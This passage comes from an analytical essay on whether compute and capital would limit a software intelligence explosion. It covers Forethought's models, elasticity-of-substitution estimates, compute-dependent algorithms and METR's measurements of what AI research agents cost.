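That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In this model, the explosion reached infinity in about 16 months, compared with five months when no retraining was needed. When the first run took 30 days, it reached infinity in about ten months.

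New capital would be more useful in a sixteen-month explosion than in a five-month one. With a wait of about half a year for chips, a five-month explosion would end before most new orders arrived. If the explosion lasted sixteen months, money raised on the first day could buy chips that run for most of the second half.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examined whether training times could keep shrinking. He calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. In most models of an explosion, improvement is continuous, like continuously compounded interest, but real AI systems improve in steps that each take time.

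If every step takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the additions become. Growth can become singular, reaching infinity by a definite date, only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. The generation time, which is how long each step takes, must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that the times have a finite sum. Steps of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, but the sum of steps of a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on grows without limit, even though they also shrink towards zero.

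Eth and Davidson's ever-shorter training runs meet this condition in theory. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real training runs could meet it, and notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim such improvements could continue indefinitely. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortens the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

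This rules out growth to infinity but still allows extremely fast growth. If each generation took a month and doubled software efficiency, software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. But Ord's result weakens the evidence from r. Even a reliable measurement of r above 1 over a few years couldn't show that growth would become singular, because that depends on what happens to the generation time much later.

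### Whether more chips make an explosion likelier

Eth and Davidson add that an explosion is even more likely than their analysis implies, because in reality developers will keep adding hardware. There is a simple argument against this claim.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and software efficiency, and in an explosion that sum has to rise. If physical compute doubles every year, its growth rate is constant, so it can't make the sum rise. Accelerating software progress would therefore cause an explosion with or without new chips, while steady growth in chips would make progress faster but couldn't start an explosion. New chips could start one only if their own growth rate rose, for instance because AI had begun to design and build them.

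The weak point in this argument is that software progress depends on chips for experiments. With the middle values in Forethought's equations, the growth rate of software is proportional to S<sup>0.05</sup> × C<sup>0.3</sup>, where S is software efficiency and C is compute for experiments. If r is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the exponent of S becomes −0.075, so every improvement makes the next one slower to find.

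If r = 0.8 and compute is fixed, software progress keeps slowing down. If compute doubles every year, software progress settles at four doublings a year, because at that rate the new chips exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements (4 × 0.075 = 1 × 0.3). Growth is then exponential but not explosive, which is consistent with the argument. But four doublings a year is the pace that Davidson and Houlden assume for recent years, so the new chips would keep progress as fast as it is today instead of letting it fade.

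The argument fails when r is exactly 1. The exponent of S is then zero, so every doubling of compute makes software progress 23% faster, with no limit. Growth would be faster than exponential but would not become infinite in finite time. If r were slightly below 1, progress could accelerate for many years before its rate levelled off.

The argument is nearly right about what makes progress explosive, but that doesn't settle whether capital limits progress. In Forethought's model, doubling the compute for experiments makes software progress 23% faster whatever the value of r, or 52% faster if the extra chips also run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency at the middle values makes further progress only about 3.5% faster. Capital would therefore still limit progress during an explosion if a developer could turn money into working chips before the explosion ended.

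### What fixed compute must not do

Installed hardware is enough only if fixed compute does not cap research output. In the toy model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month whether two or two million of them share the same chips for experiments. Davidson and Houlden are more careful, but they assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between cognitive labour and compute. Under that assumption, research input can grow without limit even with no additional experiments. A thousand times as much cognitive labour raises it about 32-fold, and a million times as much raises it a thousandfold.

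If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much faster software can progress, however many AI researchers the chips could run. Forethought calculates that at 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, software could never progress more than about six times as fast as it did before automation.

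## The objection that experiments need compute

Many people who doubt a software intelligence explosion think the elasticity is below 1. They argue that once researchers get as much as they can from each experiment, another million AI researchers sharing the same chips would add very little.

Someone who expects an explosion might accept this but reply that progress would still be very fast at that point. Sceptics answer that it wouldn't stay fast, because each improvement takes more experiments than the last and a fixed number of chips can't run them quickly enough.

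### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Davidson used it to restate the objection in an April 2025 research note for Forethought:

Y = [aK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour, and a is the weight on compute, which Davidson set at 0.5. If K and L both start at 1, Y also starts at 1, and a later Y of 10 means progress is ten times as fast as before automation. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 1 corresponds to ρ = 0, and an elasticity below 1 corresponds to a negative ρ.

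When ρ is negative, economists call labour and compute complements. As L grows without limit, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks to zero and Y approaches a<sup>1/ρ</sup>K. This is the ceiling on the pace of progress, and only more compute can raise it.

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K<sup>a</sup>L<sup>1 − a</sup>. Davidson and Houlden's model takes this form, which has no ceiling. When ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and a large enough workforce could make progress without experiments.

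Nobody knows the value of ρ for AI research. Davidson was answering Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which took the elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of manufacturing. That figure corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which gives the sixfold limit. At ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times today's pace.

Epoch AI went further and concluded that with an elasticity of 0.7, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from. The formula alone doesn't imply it, because the formula limits how fast software can improve but not how far.

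Epoch AI also observed that, of the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress, each three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. It added that programmers had long been automating their own work, first with libraries of ready-made code and then with language models, without any dramatic acceleration in research. But that observation dates from early 2025, and Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, so newer evidence on this point should count for more.

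### How much extra chips would be worth

The same formula shows what additional compute would do during an explosion. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and automation raises cognitive labour 1,000-fold while the stock of chips stays the same. L<sup>ρ</sup> falls from 1 to 0.25, the expression in brackets falls from 1 to 0.63, and the pace of progress rises from 1 to 10.4.

If the developer doubles its compute for experiments, the expression in brackets falls to 0.56 and the pace of progress rises by 73% to 18.0. Before automation, the same doubling would have raised the pace by only 40%.

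| ρ | Elasticity | Ceiling | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Gain from doubling compute before automation | Gain from doubling compute after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 38% | 91% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10.4 | 40% | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | None | 31.6 | 41% | 41% |

If labour and compute are complements, extra compute is worth more during an explosion than before it. A company with a thousand times as much labour has far more ideas than it can test, so compute is its scarce input. This is almost the opposite of the claim that new funding stops mattering once AI can do AI research.

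Cobb-Douglas does little to support the claim. Doubling compute still makes progress 41% faster after automation, and the absolute gain is larger because progress is already much faster. Extra experiment compute would lose its value only if the two inputs were substitutes.

These figures include only compute for experiments. After automation, a developer could also use new chips to run more AI researchers, which was impossible before. The formula implies that doubling both inputs would double the pace of progress, whatever the value of ρ.

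New chips may still arrive too late for capital to bind during a short explosion. But if ρ is zero or below, the formula rules out the possibility that capital stops binding because developers no longer have much use for extra compute.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher ceiling

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He thought these estimates were weak evidence about AI. The studies behind them often compare situations whose ratios of labour to capital differ by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude.

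Most of the studies also cover short periods. Studies of longer periods tend to give higher values of ρ, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth quite well. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thought that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But that would help only if AI research can be done with far fewer experiments, which the sceptics doubt.

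He also pointed out that the studies measure the effect of having more workers, while an explosion would also make them smarter and faster. He cited a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times. If they are even roughly right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4, because this change alone would take progress past the ceiling that value implies.

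However, these are eight guesses rather than measurements, and a sceptic can treat a smarter workforce as just a larger L, which brings progress closer to the ceiling without raising it. Davidson's argument requires that smart researchers can do something that no number of ordinary ones could, such as learning from one experiment what others would need ten to learn.

*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence that researchers can get more out of their experiments by thinking more. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 planned machine-learning experiments with four different amounts of thinking. At the highest setting, it had to keep working while an experiment ran until it had written 200,000 tokens or received the result. The more it thought, the higher its "compute multiplier", the test's measure of how much a researcher gets out of its experiments. Labour can evidently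 replace some compute. But four settings are too few to establish how much it can replace, and the extra thinking also uses compute.

Davidson also replies that the relevant input is experiments, not the compute used to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labor and experiments would then both grow during an explosion, and the ceiling would rise.

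He also thought the formula was too pessimistic about research with several possible routes. It describes a process limited by its weakest part, whereas AI researchers may need only one route that works. They might extrapolate from small tests, design much better experiments, build better tools around finished models or use those models to make better training data. A shortage of compute would prevent an explosion only if it held back all of these routes.

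Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who reviewed the evidence in 2026, suspected that large gains without more training compute are hard to find, since otherwise people would probably have found them already. He accepted that a workforce of geniuses might do better. He was less sure that his argument applied to data, and thought it possible that AI could set off an explosion just by building better training environments.

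Davidson's last reason was that he found such low ceilings hard to believe, since they would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers. After talking to AI researchers about what so much labour could do, he considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is an intuition, and he acknowledged that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. But the case for −0.4 rests on an analogy with factories, which isn't much stronger evidence.

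He concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would therefore have little effect in the early stages of an explosion. This seems a little optimistic. When labour has grown 100-fold, progress is 6 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times as fast at ρ = 0. At 1,000-fold the figures are 10 and 32, already a threefold difference, and at 100,000-fold they are 20 and 316.

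Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion despite limited compute at 10% to 40%. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Ho gave about 15% for a similar event, which is within Davidson's range, so the two differ more in emphasis than in their forecasts.

### Experiments near the frontier

Davidson's point that experiments will need less compute holds for models of a fixed ability. But a developer wants to improve its next and most capable model, and tests on much smaller models may not show how. It may need near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to its largest training runs. Davidson gave the example of an experiment that uses 1% of a developer's compute. A hundred of these use all of its compute, however efficient its software becomes.

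Davidson answered that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's compute. He also argued that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should already have slowed. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments, but algorithms had kept improving.

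Henry Josephson, who studied the question with colleagues at the University of Chicago, replied in a guest article for Epoch AI in May 2025. He thought Davidson's point was fair but overlooked how much the meaning of "small" had changed. An experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with training GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than leading companies had for such tests a few years earlier. Josephson suspected that experiments of this size were large enough to show which ideas would work at full scale.

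Davidson's historical argument refutes the strict version of the objection, in which progress depends on how many near-frontier experiments researchers can run. But it doesn't show that progress would continue on fixed hardware, because experiments kept growing in absolute size throughout the period he describes. That growth would stop in an explosion that ran on installed hardware.

The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments are good enough. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and that automated research might improve these predictions.

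They conclude that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. By September 2026, Davidson had co-authored a fairly even assessment of the objection he had argued against.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing analogy with an estimate based on data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

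The method relies on compute having become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep that ratio the same. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

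Whitfill and Wu first treated compute itself as the input and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (ρ of about 0.6), which would make labour and compute very good substitutes. In the earlier example, with a thousand times as much labour, doubling compute for experiments would speed up progress by only about 1%. If this estimate is right, new money for experiments would then make little difference.

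They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages because training runs had grown so large. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also runs more near-frontier experiments.

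If this second version is right, buying more compute doesn't necessarily speed up research. A company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its final training runs can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Its next model will benefit from the larger training run, but to speed up research, the company would have to give experiments a larger share of its chips.

The data can't show which version is right, mainly because the companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Using a fixed ratio meant assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They acknowledge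 that this could make their estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year.

The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. Both estimates also depend on staff counts that include people who don't do research, and on many wages that Whitfill and Wu inferred from job advertisements and similar sources.

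They repeated the analysis in several ways and described the results as qualitatively similar. Most of them were:

| Data used | Elasticity with compute as the input | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

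The 0.89 in the last row is an exception, because an elasticity below 1 makes labour and compute complements and brings back the ceiling. That ceiling would be high, roughly 300 times today's pace, and the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an elasticity of 1. Even so, changing the price calculation was enough to move the more optimistic estimate below 1, the most important threshold in the debate.

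Whitfill and Wu also find that if the elasticity is above 1, whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to software research, as in models without compute. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion. Their calculation assumes that better algorithms don't let the same chips run more useful experiments. If Davidson is right that they do, both inputs grow together and the ceiling need not stop an explosion.

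An elasticity of exactly 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) removes the ceiling, but compute still matters. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill gave compute a weight of about two thirds in AI research, which cuts the returns to software research to a third when chips are fixed. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's equal weights would only halve the estimates, but even the highest would then be slightly below 1. An explosion under Cobb-Douglas therefore depends on gains that these estimates leave out, such as improvements made after a model's main training.

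### Algorithms that need large training runs

Compute may be a bottleneck for training as well as for testing ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for training, experiments and inference as separate possible bottlenecks. Training compute could be one because some of the best algorithms are worth much more in a large training run than in a small one.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Josephson and his colleagues, calls these algorithms compute-dependent. Their main example is the transformer, which compares every token in a text with every other token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. This overhead can outweigh the benefits in a small model, and earlier researchers found that the older LSTM was more efficient at small scales. The transformer makes much better use of compute in a large model.

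Another example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a serious problem, so it didn't look very useful. It became important once models grew.

Josephson's team tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Three improvements that work at any scale together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention saved no compute in training. The team also reviewed published work and credited the largest compute-dependent advances with cutting compute by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson guessed that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the gains so far. That figure is rough, because the team tested only one small model and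 classified many of the algorithms from published descriptions.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides better evidence, because Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained models of many sizes. They compared the modern transformer with the LSTM and with a transformer stripped of most improvements made since 2017. For each design, they measured how quickly prediction errors fell as training compute increased.

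The two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. The revised version of the paper puts the transformer's measured advantage at 7.9 to 29 times, slightly higher than in the first version. The fitted curves imply that this advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute.

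Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023, and estimated that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Saving in compute at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Change from the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6 times |

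The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. At a budget of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model needs, the total gain could be as little as 20 times, which is less than hardware improved over ten years. The gains in algorithms therefore went mainly to developers that also bought enough chips to use them.

This estimate is fragile. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and did not measure the effects of better data or of training methods introduced after 2023. A more carefully tuned LSTM might also have done better.

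Ho's review for Epoch AI uses these results to explain how GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 could differ so much in software efficiency when their designs are fairly similar. The models came out almost six years apart, so if software becomes ten times as efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Larger training runs may be part of the explanation.

Better data is another possible explanation. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use large models to write examples for smaller ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute (not counting the compute used to train the teacher). Ho also noted that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. He believes both causes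 matter but doesn't know how much each contributed.

The distinction affects how much progress AI researchers could make on the chips a company already has. They might keep producing gains from better data. But to the extent that past gains came from larger training runs, they were bought with money and are wrongly credited to human researchers in models of an explosion.

Compute-dependent algorithms don't rule out an explosion either. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that they can support a case for or against one, depending on the rest of the model. A company with very many chips can already train at a scale where some undiscovered design might have an enormous advantage. If AI researchers found that design, the company could benefit at once without buying anything. DeepSeek did something similar on a smaller scale with V3, whose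 final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. The most helpful improvements were compute-dependent, and DeepSeek had enough hardware to use them.

### Research on small budgets

Suppose a developer has a million AI researchers and 50,000 chips for experiments. If it divides the chips evenly, twenty researchers share each one, and they could easily reject an idea as good as the transformer because it performs badly in a tiny model. The researchers could pool the chips and run a thousand experiments on 50 chips each, or ten experiments on 5,000 chips each. Larger experiments are more reliable, but running them would leave most ideas untested.

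Researchers can look for compute-dependent algorithms using less compute by training models of several small sizes and checking whether a new design's advantage grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues did this for the transformer in three days, using eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. A million AI researchers could repeat such a test for thousands of designs.

The eventual size of the advantage is hard to predict. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes of their two curves by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. A developer can use small experiments to find promising designs, but would still want to test the best few in much larger runs.

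Extrapolation from small training runs has gone wrong before. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used fairly small runs to work out how a developer should divide its compute between a larger model and more training data. They recommended too little data, partly because their models were small. DeepMind researchers published a correction in 2022. The error made little difference at the scales OpenAI had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would have wasted nearly three quarters of a developer's compute at 2023 budgets.

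More cognitive labour would help developers avoid such mistakes and choose better designs to test at scale, but it can't replace the large tests themselves. If AI researchers produce good candidates faster than a developer can test them, more chips would speed up progress, and capital would limit progress whenever the developer could buy or rent those chips in time.

Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring this directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. Few organisations outside the leading companies could afford the largest tests. These companies also have years of records showing which small experiments correctly predicted the results of large ones. Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making such data public in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

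## What it costs to run AI researchers

An AI researcher needs chips to think as well as to run experiments. A language model writes its plans, code and reasoning one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. A company therefore has to keep paying to use a model after training it. The number of AI researchers it can run equals its available inference compute divided by the compute each one uses.

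### A day's work at list prices

The price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in December 2026, gives a rough idea of what it costs to run AI researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens of new text the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Rereading stored text costs only $0.20 per million tokens. That low price matters because an agent works in many small steps and rereads its earlier work at each one.

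Suppose an agent runs around the clock and takes 5,000 steps a day. At each step it rereads 100,000 tokens, reads 2,000 new ones and writes 400:

| Activity | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading stored text | 500 million | $100 |
| Reading new text | 10 million | $80 |
| Writing | 2 million | $80 |
| Total | 512 million | $260 |

This comes to about $95,000 a year, excluding a small charge for storing text. The token counts are assumptions, and a real agent could easily use several times more or fewer.

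METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, or $300,000 a year. At that rate, the researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, nearly five times as much as the agent's day. But if the agent needs five days to do what the researcher does in one, the work costs about the same either way.

The developer's own cost is lower than the list price, which must also cover research, idle chips and any profit. Anthropic charged half price for its 5.1 models on requests it could process in batches. Unless it lost money on those requests, computing cost it no more than half the list price. But when chips are scarce, a developer that uses them for its own research gives up sales, so the list price may be closer to the real cost.

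Actual use varies enormously. In *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, Popular AI (2026) explains that an agent workday is eight hours of running time, not a measure of output. OpenAI therefore runs about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one of the agents in the example for each researcher. Its heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, enough to pay for nearly 90 such agents.

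### From chips to researchers

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. If the developer's own cost is half the list price, the data centre could run about 180,000 of the agents in the example. At the full list price, the same money would pay for 90,000.

Earlier estimates of the number of AIs, such as Davidson's ten trillion AGIs and Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI researchers, were much higher. At the prices Aschenbrenner used in 2024, each of his AI researchers would have cost about $1,600 a year, a sixtieth of the cost in the example. His price of about $30 per million tokens written explains little of the difference, but his AI researchers wrote only 144,000 tokens a day. The agent in the example writes 14 times as many and reads more than 3,500 times as many.

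Token use has increased because reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and agents repeatedly plan, write code, run it and correct their mistakes. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) states that a single agent task uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a simple chat prompt. It also states that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April, after expanding its use of Anthropic's coding agent.

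### Why long tasks cost more

AI evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions a simple explanation for such horizons, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work.

This would make long tasks expensive. An agent with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, 25% for an eight-hour task and about 6% for a sixteen-hour task. If it starts again after each failure, it needs an average of two, four and sixteen attempts respectively. The cost of each hour of finished work therefore rises eightfold from the four-hour task to the sixteen-hour task. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would need only four attempts on average for the sixteen-hour task.

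This calculation assumes that someone can recognise failures cheaply and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will probably keep failing.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord estimated models' hourly rates from a METR chart that showed how their time horizons grew with the money spent on each task. He divided the cost by the time horizon. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The rates rose steeply as models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still have failed half the time.

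Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, the newest models might be able to do long tasks years before they could do them economically.

Ord's hourly rates are probably too high. The budget on the chart is a cap for each task, and it has to cover the longer, more expensive tasks that help raise the model's horizon. A model may complete most two-hour tasks for much less. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from the prices of an older one, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. The chart is fairly good evidence that a single model costs more per hour as people push it towards its limit, but much weaker evidence that each new model costs more per hour than the last.

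### METR's comparison with human researchers

In July 2026 METR proposed a more direct measure, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person, working separately, would improve the same piece of software equally. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, in 82 steps.

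To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each of the 82 steps, then raised the model's estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500.

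Six models then tried to improve the 78th record, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Each worked alone with 32 H100s for up to five days and could spend $10,000 on tokens and chip time. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

| Model | Confirmed improvement | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
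| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models also made real progress, and the weaker of them had a horizon of $600. All these sums are small compared with the $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the speedrun.

The results depend heavily on the price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could make a 1% improvement for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The comparison also counts the cost of experiments for the agents but not for the humans. However, the contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chip time across all their records.

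Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, so their thinking was fairly cheap. METR believes a more economical set-up would save money but wouldn't raise the expenditure horizons much, because the agents ran short of good ideas. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the best two models' changes. He described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data.

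Cunningham (2026) had already argued in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, a larger budget soon stops helping, and money doesn't limit what agents contribute. But in METR's test, the newer models' results kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, while the oldest two models' results stopped improving almost at once. Better models may therefore make capital more useful, because they can use a larger budget to keep improving their results.

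The test is also out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer steps. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. An agent that beats people at every budget has no expenditure horizon, because its cost curve never crosses theirs.

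METR's July test also didn't measure what people and agents can do together. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a trained model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. For such teams, the saving in salaries could justify a large token bill even if the agent couldn't do the work alone.

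### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates efficiency gains, which make AI researchers cheaper to run, from capability gains, which let them do new kinds of tasks. Better work for the same money counts as an efficiency gain.

The model uses a version of the formula for labour and compute:

R = [α<sup>1 − ρ</sup>X<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1 − ρ</sup>L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

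R is research output, L is the human workforce, and α is the share of tasks AI can do. X is the AI workforce, measured by the number of human researchers it could replace on those tasks, and equals inference compute multiplied by efficiency. The paper's main value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, which makes ρ about −0.64. The formula applies when there is enough AI labour for people to leave the tasks AI can do entirely to AI. Otherwise people also work on those tasks, and R is L + X.

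X is the product of inference compute and efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. The formula therefore also gives the value of spending more on running AI researchers. The table below shows research output when the AI workforce is 100 or 200 times the size of the human one. An output of 1 is what the human researchers would produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output with 100 times the human workforce | Output with 200 times | Gain from doubling |
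|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3% |
| 75% | 23 | 26 | 15% |
| 90% | 68 | 104 | 52% |
| 99% | 101 | 200 | 98% |

When AI can do only half the tasks, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. Near full automation, doubling the AI workforce almost doubles output. Extra spending on inference therefore raises output more as automation proceeds, provided the AI workforce is already large. If the AI workforce is only as large as the human one, doubling it raises output by 36% even when AI can do only half the tasks.

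An explosion in this model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks, and its total output stops growing while new ideas become harder to find.

The paper expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return on efficiency is Eth and Davidson's r, measured mainly for running models rather than training them. The return on capability is calculated the same way, from how fast AI's progress raises the limit that human work sets on research output. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The return on capability is high mainly because time horizons have grown so quickly. The paper estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI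 do about 60% of the work that still needed people.

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, although the paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so the cost of running AI researchers appears more likely to prevent an explosion than any limit on what they can do. But the model leaves out compute for training and experiments, and a shortage of either could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

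### Falling prices and growing use

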